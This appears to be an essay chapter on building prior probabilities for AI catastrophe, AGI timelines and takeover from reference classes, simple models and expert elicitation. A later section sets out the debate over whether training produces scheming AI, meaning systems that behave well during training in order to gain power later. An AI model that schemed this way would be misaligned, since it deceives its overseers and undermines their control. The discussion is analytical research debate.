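Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), followed this procedure for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms people across a very wide range of tasks. To his knowledge, nobody had tried it before. He calls the result a rough, non-academic exercise and asks readers not to treat it as the final word. It is a good example because he published his lists of cases and his spreadsheet, so readers can trace each number and change the weights.

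The class he trusts most is the arrival of a species much more capable than those already present. About half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out shortly after humans reached them. But humans may be exceptional. As far as he knows, the other seven living great ape species have caused no extinctions, so he also divides the 50% by eight, which gives 6.25% per great ape species. Dividing the 50% by the roughly 450 primate species gives 0.11%. He also uses projections of future mammal extinctions and the effects of mammals that people introduced to islands, where each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points.

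Converting these figures to fifty years requires an assumption about how fast AI would change the world, because the megafauna disappeared over thousands of years. Freitas-Groff considers two possibilities. If AI changes the world at the pace of a biological species, it would cause almost no extinctions in its first fifty years. If the pace depends on the amount of computation, AI systems would need less than fifty years to match everything human brains had computed by the time the megafauna died out. He gives weight to both, and his fifty-year average is 6.69%, about three quarters of his 8.91% average for a species' whole lifetime.

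Another class consists of known threats to human survival with empirically based risk estimates, such as asteroids, supernovae, nuclear war and biological attacks. The weighted average of these estimates is about 1.08 in a million per year, or 0.0054% over fifty years. The figure for extinction alone should be even lower, because some of the estimates include milder events. The asteroid estimates count any asteroid more than 10 kilometres across, and several others include a permanent collapse of civilisation that leaves survivors.

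He also looks at inventions that people might have expected to cause extinction, at accidents involving AI systems, and at defects in ordinary products. He gives the most weight to new species, then to known threats, and much less to the rest. His fifty-year results for extinction are as follows.

| Reference class | Lowest and highest estimate | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
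|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Known extinction threats | 0 to 0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Product defects | 0.00000002% to 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| AI incidents | 0 to 0.104% | 0.0718% | 0.139% |

When he combines everything, the arithmetic mean is 3.75% and the geometric mean is 0.032%. He concludes that the prior for extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes.

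His fifty-year rates cover the first fifty years after superhuman AI appears, and those years end in 2070 only if it appeared in 2020. If it arrives in 2050, only twenty of the fifty years fall before 2070, and if it never arrives, it cannot cause extinction. Getting a probability for a calendar date therefore requires combining his rates with a separate estimate of when such AI will exist.

Freitas-Groff also estimated the share of humanity's resources that superhuman AI would control. He looked at how much land and living matter humans have taken over, how much of the economy governments and companies control, how much work machines could do, and how often major inventions have transformed the world. The resulting priors run from 5% to 60%. He was surprised that they were so much higher than the priors for extinction.

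"Control" is a slightly misleading word here. When a reader of the forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* asked about it, Freitas-Groff explained that he meant how much of the value of civilisation's future will depend on what AI systems do, though people might still be directing those systems. The 5% to 60% is therefore not a probability that humanity loses control.

Some of the figures can't be right. An average must lie between the lowest and highest estimates, but the geometric mean for AI incidents, 0.139%, is higher than the largest estimate in the class. For the share of the economy that AI might run within fifty years, the arithmetic mean is 30.5%, which is below the lowest estimate of 34.3%. The summary also gives 6.69% for newly dominant species, while the detailed section gives 8.24%. These errors hardly affect the extinction range, because AI incidents carry little weight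 and the two species figures are close. The error in the economy figure matters more for the range on resources. If people disputed the prior, a second person would need to redo the spreadsheet.

### The inventions class worked through

No invention has caused human extinction, so the observed base rate for threatening inventions is zero. This doesn't mean the next one is perfectly safe, because we would expect a short run of safe cases even if the danger were real. Building a prior therefore requires a way to turn "none so far" into a probability above zero.

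The usual tool is the Beta distribution, a family of curves that describe uncertainty about a rate between 0 and 1. Two numbers, a and b, set the shape of the curve, and its mean is a/(a + b). If p is the chance that a threatening invention causes extinction, a Beta(a, b) prior is proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

The probability that n independent inventions all pass without an extinction is (1 − p)^n. Multiplying the two gives another Beta curve, with b + n in place of b, so the probability that the next invention causes extinction is

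a / (a + b + n)

Freitas-Groff sets a and b to 0.5, which simplifies the formula to 0.5/(n + 1). This gives 6.25% for 7 inventions and 0.61% for 81.

He went through an online timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could tell a plausible story of catastrophe. There are 81 if each is counted separately, or 9 if they are grouped into broad categories so that an invention which merely replaced an earlier one doesn't count again. He also estimated how many past inventions would have worried him from the share of today's emerging technologies that do, which gives about 7. (His own highest figure, 6.33%, corresponds to 6.9 inventions.) He acknowledges that all three counts depend on what one person finds threatening.

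The answer also depends on a and b. Beta(0.5, 0.5) is the Jeffreys prior, which statisticians designed so that, in a technical sense, it favours no value of the rate over another. Beta(1, 1) is the flat prior and gives 1/(n + 2), about twice the Jeffreys estimate. An author could instead use Beta(0.01, 0.99), which starts from a 1% chance of extinction per invention.

| Inventions without an extinction | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(0.01, 0.99) |
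|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.25% | 11.1% | 0.125% |
| 9 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 0.10% |
| 81 | 0.61% | 1.2% | 0.012% |

The highest entry is about 900 times the lowest, and every entry is consistent with the fact that no invention has caused extinction.

The Jeffreys prior is hard to defend as a description of what a detached observer would believe. Before the observer has looked at any invention, the prior assigns a 50% chance that a threatening invention causes extinction, and a 20% chance that such inventions cause extinction more than nine times out of ten. Annan's complaint about flat priors for climate sensitivity applies here too. Freitas-Groff agrees that 3.94% is probably too high and suggests treating it as an upper bound, since the calculation ignores everything else people know, including that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years.

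A record of only 7 inventions can do little to correct a bad starting estimate. If the true rate were 6.25%, all seven would pass safely 64% of the time, and if it were 0.1%, they would do so 99% of the time. The likelihood ratio is less than 1.6 in favour of the lower rate, which is weaker evidence than the worrying test result in the earlier example. With 81 inventions the ratio is about 170, which is strong evidence. Whether the history of technology is much use for estimating the danger therefore depends on whether 7 or 81 inventions are counted. Counting 81 assumes that each was an independent trial, which is doubtful for inventions that resemble one another, such as successive kinds of explosive.

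People can only count past inventions if none of them caused extinction, so they will count zero extinctions however dangerous the inventions were. Freitas-Groff raises this selection effect for natural hazards such as asteroids, and thinks it matters less for dangers that people created recently. To the extent that it applies to inventions, the survival record is weaker evidence than the formula assumes.

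### Averaging the classes

The choice of how to combine the classes can also change the result by a factor of a hundred. An arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by the number of classes. A geometric mean, in the version Freitas-Groff uses, multiplies the odds and takes the nth root, where n is the number of classes. The geometric mean gives very small probabilities much more influence than the arithmetic mean does.

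His three main classes show the difference. With equal weights for new species (6.69%), known threats (0.00539%) and inventions (3.94%), the arithmetic mean is 3.5% and the geometric mean is 0.54%. If a critic persuades the author to drop the known threats because asteroids have no intentions, the arithmetic mean rises to 5.3%, while the geometric mean rises almost tenfold to 5.1%. An author who uses the geometric mean therefore has to be far more confident that the lowest class belongs on the list.

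A single tiny estimate can dominate a geometric mean. Freitas-Groff's table of threats includes a yearly chance of 1 in 10^660 that the vacuum of space collapses. Including that entry unadjusted would make the combined risk from every other threat irrelevant. An estimate of exactly zero is worse because it makes the whole mean zero. He replaces zeros with the next most extreme value. This is a reasonable fix, but it also shows how little the result should depend on such entries.

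The arithmetic mean is better justified for combining reference classes. If each weight is the author's probability that the class gives the right rate for AI, the rules of probability require multiplying each rate by its weight and adding the results. A 10% chance that AI belongs with the newly dominant species contributes 0.67 percentage points, however small the other rates are. The geometric mean makes more sense as a compromise between people than as an expression of one observer's uncertainty about which comparison is right. An author could still report both, as Freitas-Groff does, because seeing 3.75% beside 0.032% shows readers how much the estimate depends on the method.

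The choice of time span has a smaller but not trivial effect. Freitas-Groff also estimated the risk from known threats per event instead of per year, meaning the chance of extinction once an attack or asteroid strike happens. This raises the average to 0.122%, about 23 times the fifty-year figure. He suggests leaning towards the per-event rate if most of the danger from superhuman AI comes soon after its creation.

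Averaging cannot fix the problems with the weakest reference classes. The product defects range from a tiny chance of dying from recalled meat to the 58.5% of car models that manufacturers recalled within fifty years, and it is unclear which of these corresponds to an AI catastrophe. Using the AI incidents means extrapolating from a few deaths to eight billion. The extrapolated probability is zero under a normal distribution and can reach about 1 in 10,000 per year under a Pareto distribution, which has a much heavier tail. None of the distributions passed a test of fit. Freitas-Groff warns that this part merits great scepticism, and an author looking for a consensus prior would do better to leave it out.

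### The reference class problem

The difficulty isn't specific to AI, and philosophers call it the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many classes, the outcome has a different frequency in each, and the counts don't determine which frequency applies. For example, a 60-year-old cyclist who smokes belongs to the classes of cyclists and smokers, which have different death rates.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the reference class problem arise for all the main interpretations of probability, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief (credences), though people often regard it as a problem only for those who define probability as frequency. A person can hold any consistent beliefs about the cyclist, but if they want those beliefs to be a sensible guide to action, they have to decide which facts about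 the cyclist should count. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes a similar point about medicine, that calling a probability a credence leaves open the real question of which objective considerations should constrain it.

Hájek thinks part of the problem disappears if every probability is conditional. The cyclist has one probability of dying this year given that he cycles and another given that he smokes, and the two do not conflict. This matches the rule that an author must specify what the detached observer knows. But the observer knows that AI is a new invention, a possible rival to humans and a threat that people have argued about. The probability that matters is conditional on all three, and no past case fits all three. Hájek accepts that people must still decide which probability to rely on in practice.

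The cases in a narrower class resemble the new case more closely, but there are usually fewer of them. A reader suggested to Freitas-Groff that the best comparison for humans facing AI is other human species facing *Homo sapiens*, because those species lived much as *Homo sapiens* did and would have competed with it for the same resources. He had considered this comparison and left it out. Although closer, it was too uncertain to improve on the looser one. He thought that perhaps 1 of about 18 such species (5.6%) had died out because of *Homo sapiens*, and he believed that climate change had caused most of the extinctions and that some groups had disappeared by interbreeding.

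Narrowing the set of past cases can also change the estimate greatly. Humans arrived suddenly in the Americas and Australia, where 62% to 80% of the megafauna died out. In Africa and Eurasia, where large animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for much longer, 11% to 26% did. If AI capabilities advance slowly enough for people to adapt, the African and Eurasian figure may be the better guide. But an author has to forecast how AI will develop to choose between these figures, and the past cases were supposed to help with that forecast.

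*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem when someone estimates many individual probabilities at once, but can't solve it for one individual. A hospital that predicts outcomes for 50,000 patients can check which of its groupings lead to poor predictions. Extinction can happen only once, so estimates of its probability can't be checked this way.

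### Whether AI extinction has a usable class

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this problem prevents anyone from building a reliable prior for AI extinction from past cases. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they rank cases from most to least predictable. Past coin tosses are a highly reliable guide to the next one. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which records the insurer uses, but the business can tolerate that much variation. Geopolitical events are harder to predict. Tetlock's example is a Greek exit from the eurozone, which had no precedent, though a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

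They argue that extinction from AI is much further along this range than anything in geopolitics. They consider animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but reject them all as a basis for numerical estimates. In their view, these cases provide no evidence about the two main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They accept that past events can offer qualitative insights.

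Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact that would end civilisation, even though nobody has recorded one. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. They can extend that relationship to large impacts, because small and large impacts obey the same physics, and estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. There is no comparable reason to think that an AI system deleting a company's files and one killing everybody are small and large examples of the same process.

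*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also concludes that estimates of existential risk from AI can't draw on historical data as other risk assessments do, and that there is no standard method for producing them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of AI and economic growth, finds no precedents or close analogies for the probability of doom. It instead examines how high a probability a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth.

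Narayanan and Kapoor concede, however, that the uniqueness of AI extinction is "a matter of degree, not kind", and that no choice of reference class is ever clearly correct. Their argument therefore supports giving any base rate a wide range and modest weight, but it doesn't establish that past cases carry no information. As they say, animal extinctions are not evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI, but an author can estimate that separately and use the extinctions only to estimate what might happen afterwards. Loss of control is harder to separate from the comparison, because people would design the AI, whereas mammoths had no part in designing the humans who hunted them. Freitas-Groff mentions human design as a reason his species estimates might be too high.

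In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus objects that many serious risks lack a clear reference class and that people still have to reason about them. Her example is nuclear escalation, which governments can't ignore even though the world has seen only one wartime use of nuclear weapons and several close calls. She thinks the value of estimating such a risk lies partly in asking how the estimate would change if some event occurred, such as an attempt by Ukraine to retake Crimea. She also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make a claim about the size of AI risk themselves when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase it. That claim requires comparing two probabilities, even if nobody writes them down.

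Nuclear war is a weaker precedent than Hickman suggests, because the weapons exist and analysts know what they do. Another of her examples better supports using numbers, though partly unintentionally. She imagines someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happens, this person raises their estimate to one in a thousand. That is inconsistent with their earlier estimates, because the probability of a catastrophe after an attack can be at most the overall probability of a catastrophe divided by the probability of an attack, or one in ten thousand. To reach one in a thousand consistently, they must have started at one in a hundred thousand or higher, or thought the attack less likely. Nobody could have found the inconsistency if the person had expressed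 both beliefs only in words such as "negligible" and "unlikely".

### When each side brings its own class

A common complaint about this method is that it leads to "reference class tennis". A worried reader proposes the extinction of the megafauna as the comparison, a doubtful reader proposes failed predictions of the end of the world, and neither accepts the other's choice. They end up arguing about comparisons instead of probabilities, and both may have picked their comparison because they already knew what number it would produce.

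Freitas-Groff considers this objection informative but not very damaging. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of results can show what range is reasonable. It also shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a very high or very low number. Among his classes, only the megafauna that humans wiped out give a probability of extinction of around 50% or more. A person who starts that high must either put most of the weight on that class or have other evidence. A person who starts below 0.01% must give almost no weight to the inventions class. If they take an arithmetic average of that class, using his mean of 3.94% for it, and the known threats, the inventions can have only about 0.1% of the weight.

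The spread is limited evidence because it reflects the classes that one person thought of and could find data for. Adding ten more natural hazards would lower the average without adding information about AI. He admits that the "playing field for reference class tennis is large". A range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 contains both the worried reader's 5% and the doubtful reader's 0.1%, so it gives neither a reason to change their estimate.

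The two readers can still learn something by converting their disagreement into weights. Suppose they agree to consider only two classes, the megafauna at 50% and the known extinction threats at 0.00539%, and to take a weighted arithmetic mean. The worried reader's 5% then corresponds to a weight of 10% on the megafauna, and the doubtful reader's 0.1% to a weight of 0.2%. These weights still differ by a factor of about fifty, but the readers now disagree about how likely it is that humans would stand to AI roughly as the megafauna stood to humans. They can discuss parts of that question, including whether AI systems would compete with people for land and energy, whether the systems would arrive suddenly, and how much it helps that people design and train them.

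To make it harder to pick a reference class for the answer it gives, an author can fix the membership rule before counting, let an opponent nominate a class, and report how the result changes when each class is left out. The author should also choose the weights before seeing the combined figure. These steps don't remove judgement, and Freitas-Groff never claims to have removed it. In the comments on his work, he wrote that his own final probabilities are higher than the priors he derived. He offers the priors as a starting point, which is how an author would use a consensus prior.

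Freitas-Groff also notes that the fate of other animals under human domination already motivates much of the worry about superhuman AI. People often express this worry by remarking that gorillas now depend on humans for their survival. Anyone whose prior already gives weight to the megafauna can't then present the gorillas as further evidence.

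## Building a prior from a simple model

The rule used to estimate a probability from a run of safe inventions also applies to a goal researchers have pursued for decades without reaching. If two people agree on how many attempts have failed and how hard the goal looked at the start, they can use a short formula to calculate the chance that the next attempt succeeds.

Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) applies this idea to the arrival of AGI, which he defines as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. The report, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimates when this capability might arrive, not the risk it would pose.

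Davidson's detached observer went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that most people treat as the start of AI research. Once a year the observer learns how much research and computing power has gone into AI and whether AGI exists yet, but nothing else about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what probability the observer should give in 2021 to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. He chose that date because Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, had estimated in 2016 that the chance of transformative AI within twenty years was above 10%.

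### Laplace's rule

Davidson starts from a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose someone knows only that the sun has risen on each of the last N days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and put a flat prior on that chance. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the fraction of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

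If each of the 64 years without AGI counts as a failed trial, Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance over the sixteen years to 2036.

The rule starts with implausibly high odds. In 1956, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. The people at Dartmouth knew little about how to build AGI, but they could have known that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. If the starting estimate is far too high, the estimate after 64 years without success will also be too high.

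The early figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of time unit. With two-year trials, the chance of AGI within ten years is 83%, and with monthly trials it is 99%. The forecast for 2036 hardly changes, because 64 years of failure outweigh two imaginary observations whatever the trial length. The choice of unit therefore matters most when there is little or no record of trials.

### The four inputs

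Davidson replaces Laplace's fixed assumptions with four inputs that the author of an argument has to choose and defend:

- the first-trial probability, f, which is the chance of success on the first trial;
- the number of virtual successes, v, which sets how firmly the observer holds to f as failures accumulate;
- the start date, before which failures tell the observer almost nothing about later chances;
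- the definition of a trial, such as a calendar year.

After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

1 / (1/f + n/v)

This is the Beta rule from the inventions example, a/(a + b + n), with a equal to v and b chosen so that the initial mean is f. Laplace's rule is the case where f is 1/2 and v is 1.

When v is 1, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials simplifies to

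m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

With f = 1/300 and yearly trials from 1956, there are 64 failures by 2020 and 16 more trials by 2036, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. An observer who repeats the calculation in 2026, after 70 failures, gets a chance of 24/393, or 6.1%, by 2050. The table gives both results for other values of f.

| First-trial probability | Years from 1956 for an even chance | 2020 to 2036 | 2026 to 2050 |
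|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 20% | 25% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 12% | 17% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 4.2% | 6.1% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 1/3000 | 2,999 | 0.5% | 0.8% |

It is easiest to argue about f using the second column. Few people have an opinion on whether the chance in 1956 was 1/300 or 1/1000, but many could say whether they would have expected AGI to take 300 years or 1,000. Davidson favours values between 1/1000 and 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300, based on how long ambitious research goals and comparable breakthroughs have taken. He thinks others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more in either direction.

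Choosing f by the probability it implies over a fixed number of years also removes the dependence on the time unit. Suppose the observer assigns a 10% chance to success in the first twenty years. That requires f = 1/181 with yearly trials and f = 1/2161 with monthly trials. Both values give a 6.2% chance of success from 2020 to 2036.

Davidson chooses v by asking how much a run of failures should change someone's estimate. Suppose the yearly chance of success starts at 1/100 and a century passes without success. If v is 0.1, the chance drops to 1/1100, which he considers far too large a change. If v is 10, it drops only to 1/110, which he considers too small a change because a century of failure would have been fairly surprising. He settles on values between 0.5 and 1. The choice matters little when f is low. At f = 1/300, moving v from 1 to 0.5 lowers the 2036 figure from 4.2% to 3.6%.

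The start date matters more if it is very early. People have tried to automate their work since ancient times, so a sceptic could start the count in 5000 BC. With f = 1/300, that gives a probability of 0.22% by 2036, but this start date also counts a year in the Bronze Age the same as a year of modern research. When Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 trials, and the estimate rises to about 3%.

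In this model, the failure to build AGI since the 1950s does little by itself to lower the estimate, though it is a common argument for doubt and may discredit the people who promised AGI. At f = 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Anyone who uses this model and ends up well below 5% for 2036 must have started out expecting AGI to take centuries.

### Comparison with a panel of experts

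*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports much higher probabilities from a panel of experts. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median year, if that happens, was 2050. The panel's definition is demanding: AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). This figure is approximate because the two medians may come from different people.

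The model's 6.1% and the panel's 40% are consistent, because the experts have seen what AI systems can do and the isolated observer has not. Moving from 6.1% to 40% takes a likelihood ratio of about 10, so a reader who accepts both numbers gives that much weight to everything the experts know and the observer doesn't. An opponent can dispute how much each piece of that knowledge contributes to the ratio. Starting from the panel's 40% and then adding recent progress as evidence would count that progress twice.

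Changing f alone won't raise the estimate to 40%. With v = 1 and yearly trials from 1956, no value of f gives more than 26% for 2026 to 2050, because a very high f makes the long record of failure count heavily. Counting trials from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable, gives 40% only if f is about 1/11. So people who accept 40% must either have evidence other than the number of years without success or measure effort in something other than years.

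### Counting research and computing power

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, because ten people worked on AI in some years and tens of thousands in others. Counting each researcher's year as one trial would account for this, but the field has grown so fast that most of the trials would fall in the last few years. The prior would then concentrate the probability in a narrow period that nobody in 1956 had reason to pick. Under Laplace's rule, counting trials this way raises the 2036 estimate to 71%.

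Davidson instead counts each 1% increase in the total research done so far as one trial. He gets there from a standard economic model of research in which the level of technology, A, grows at the rate

δ × L × A^φ

where L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ describes how past progress helps or hinders new work. If φ is below 1, as data on twentieth-century research suggest, each 1% increase in total research raises the level of technology by a fixed percentage. He then assumes that each such step is equally likely to produce AGI, which reflects uncertainty over many orders of magnitude about how much work AGI requires.

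He sets a new f for these trials so that the estimate would match the yearly model's if AI research had grown at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. Measured by the number of papers, it has grown at about 11% a year, so each calendar year counts as roughly two and a half ordinary ones. That gives about 164 past failures and about 41 trials in the years to 2036. The extra failures hardly affect the estimate when f is low, but the extra trials raise it from 4.2% to about 8%.

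His third definition counts 1% increases in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. To use it, Davidson has to convert between computation and research. An OpenAI analysis had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for one image-recognition task 44-fold in seven years, while total AI research roughly doubled, so he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. He also has to guess future spending. He estimates the chance of AGI at 7% if the largest training run by 2036 costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. After he adds estimates based on the computation in a human lifetime and in the whole of evolution, his central estimate for this definition is 15%.

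The lower spending assumption has already proved wrong. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. The observer may use that information, since the yearly note includes computing power, and it favours the higher figure. But using it makes the observer less detached, because investors spend such sums partly in response to impressive AI systems. An author who counts trials by computation and then cites rapid progress as evidence may therefore be counting some of that progress twice.

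Davidson combines the three definitions, giving each a weight of 30% and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. The weights have to change as trials fail to produce AGI. For example, if f = 1/100 and f = 1/1000 start with equal weight, the first implies a 61% chance of seeing no AGI in 64 years and the second a 94% chance. By 2020 their weights are therefore 39% and 61%, and the estimate for 2036 is 4.4% instead of the 5.2% that fixed weights would give. Davidson's overall estimate is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other settings he finds plausible give 1% to 18% for 2036.

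### Criticisms of the model

The isolated observer can't see the evidence that most people would look at first. Davidson says this makes his near-term figures too high, because the observer had no way to know that the best AI systems in 2021 fell far short of AGI. The figures could also be too low if a system could do nine tenths of all cognitive work, because the observer would still learn from the yearly note only that AGI did not exist.

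A variant in which AGI requires several independent achievements shows how much one such fact can matter. If the observer knows only that at least one achievement is missing, the estimate for 2036 rises slightly, from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements, provided the chance of success in the first century stays the same. If the observer instead learns that three are still missing and applies Laplace's rule to each, the chance that all three arrive by 2036 is 20% cubed, or 0.8%.

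Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, explains the model in *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022). It stresses that the result depends very heavily on f, and that the choice of comparisons behind f is subjective. Reviewers of Davidson's report proposed other comparisons, including immortality and turning lead into gold, which would lower f. Epoch AI also repeats weaknesses that Davidson listed himself, including that small changes in the definition of AGI hardly affect the method's results. It puts his combined forecast at about 11% by 2050, and concludes that AGI within this century is at least plausible. Moving from 11% to the panel's 40% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5 instead of 10, so the choice of trial accounts for a good part of the gap.

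A reader of the forum version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* rejected the approach altogether, arguing that a "first trial" is not clearly defined, has no sensible probability, and has no bearing on whether later trials succeed. Research plainly isn't a series of identical trials, and Davidson discussed the same objection at length in his reply to two of his academic reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. He answers that the formula can be used without the trials, as a curve for how long AGI might take. He also tried models in which several steps must happen in order. These give a much lower chance of AGI in the first years, but after a few decades their estimates are within a factor of two of the simple model's. This agreement depends on not knowing how many steps remain, and he accepts that other models might differ more.

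Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), written before publication, opens by contrasting papers that state their assumptions at the start with those that make readers search for them. Stating assumptions early matters more for a consensus prior than for most research, because an opponent who accepts f and v and then discovers an assumption about spending on computers will feel tricked, even if the assumption is reasonable.

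The single figure of 8% also does not show how unsure the observer should be. It could come from several methods that agree closely or from averaging 1% and 15%. A cautious ministry might prepare for AGI in the second case but not in the first.

Even with these faults, both sides could accept the yearly model as a starting point. The count of years is public, and Davidson's preferred range for f gives between 2.2% and 12% for 2026 to 2050, a much narrower spread than that between worried and doubtful readers' estimates of catastrophe. Doubtful readers get a low prior, and worried readers give up little, because the model leaves all the evidence about current systems for them to argue about afterwards. They are less likely to agree on the version that counts computing power, because someone has to supply the exchange rate and the spending forecast.

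### Indifference over an AI system's goals

Another kind of model lists the possibilities and assigns each the same probability, following what philosophers call the principle of indifference. Some arguments about AI systems' goals have this form. They concern the disputed claim that training will produce a schemer, a system that behaves well in training because it understands that doing so will help it gain power later.

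Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets out the counting argument for this claim. A system that wants what its trainers intended, or wants only to score well on its current task, must have a fairly specific goal. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or proving theorems, because any of these gives it a reason to behave well until it has power. Among the possible systems that would do well in training, schemers therefore far outnumber non-schemers. If training were equally likely to produce any of these systems, it would almost certainly produce a schemer.

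Carlsmith prefers a weaker version of the argument that does not rely on that last step. A model could be a schemer in many ways, which is a reason to take the possibility seriously unless someone explains why training would avoid it. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed systems trained by ordinary methods and capable enough to scheme, based partly on other arguments.

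The machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. Suppose a network has learned to sort its training images into ten categories and then sees ten new images. There are ten billion ways to label them, and only one is entirely correct. If training were equally likely to produce any of these labellings, the network would do no better than chance, but real networks do far better. Belrose and Pope also doubted that a trained network contains a separate goal that training picks from a list. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. In odds, that is at least 333 times lower than Carlsmith's 25%.

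The example refutes the strict version of the argument, because it shows that training is not equally likely to produce every model that fits the data. It has less force against the weaker version. A network that generalises well behaves correctly on new cases that resemble its training data, but a schemer would do that too. We therefore can't tell from good results on new images which of the two kinds of system training tends to produce.

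Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied differently, arguing that Belrose and Pope were counting the wrong things. He would count the programs that produce each behaviour instead of the behaviours themselves, which gives simple behaviours more weight. If every string of 100 binary digits is a program, a behaviour that needs only 10 digits set correctly leaves the other 90 free, and each further digit it needs halves the number of programs that produce it. Counting this way favours simple patterns over arbitrary ones, so it doesn't predict that networks will fail on new images.

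It does not settle the prior for scheming, though. For example, suppose there is one intended goal, one goal of scoring well, and 98 long-term goals that would lead to scheming. Suppose also that the intended goal takes 10 digits to specify and the goal of scoring well takes 8.

| What receives equal probability | Prior for scheming |
|---|---|
| Scheming and not scheming | 50% |
| The three kinds of system | 33% |
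| The 100 goals | 98% |
| Programs, if each scheming goal needs 14 digits | 55% |
| Programs, if each scheming goal needs 20 digits | 1.9% |

Every row describes the same 100 goals. The last two rows differ only in whether a schemer needs six more digits, for instance to work out that it is in training and plan accordingly. Nobody knows how to measure that for a real network.

Davidson could avoid a similar problem because years exist however anyone divides them, and because seventy of them have already passed. Goals have no agreed unit, and counting them uses no record of trained systems that could correct a bad division. A doubtful reader has no reason to accept the 98%, and a worried reader has no reason to accept the 1.9%. Getting both sides to start from the same prior for scheming will require grounds other than a count, such as results from tests of trained systems.

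## Building a prior from the judgements of experts and forecasters

If neither past cases nor a simple model gives a starting point that both sides accept, an author can ask people who know the subject. The easiest way is to survey them and average their answers, but an average gives every answer equal weight and ignores the reasons behind it. Health planners and earthquake engineers also need probabilities that they can't get from data alone. They use procedures in which experts hear one another's arguments and then work out what an impartial person should conclude from them.

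### The rational impartial observer

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield elicitation framework (SHELF) to turn a group of experts' knowledge into a probability distribution. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes a workshop that O'Hagan ran using SHELF in July 2014 for a UK Department of Health project. Five experts, including an epidemiologist and a director of public health, judged how much the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035.

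Before a workshop, experts read a dossier of the relevant evidence and add anything missing, because people otherwise rely on whatever comes easily to mind. At this workshop, the five experts practised making such judgements and agreed on an exact definition of the quantity. Each then privately wrote down the lowest and highest values they found plausible, a median that the true value was equally likely to fall above or below, and two quartiles that split each half into equally likely parts. O'Hagan then showed the group everyone's estimates, which differed widely, and asked for the reasons.

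O'Hagan asks experts to agree on what a rational impartial observer (RIO) might reasonably believe after seeing their estimates and hearing their discussion. He does not expect the experts themselves to end up with the same belief. RIO would find some merit in every expert's opinion but give more weight to the more persuasive arguments. The group agreed on RIO's probabilities for three outcomes, including 20% for an increase of more than 4%, and O'Hagan fitted a smooth curve to them. In his experience, groups have always agreed on RIO's view, even though their members leave with different views of their own.

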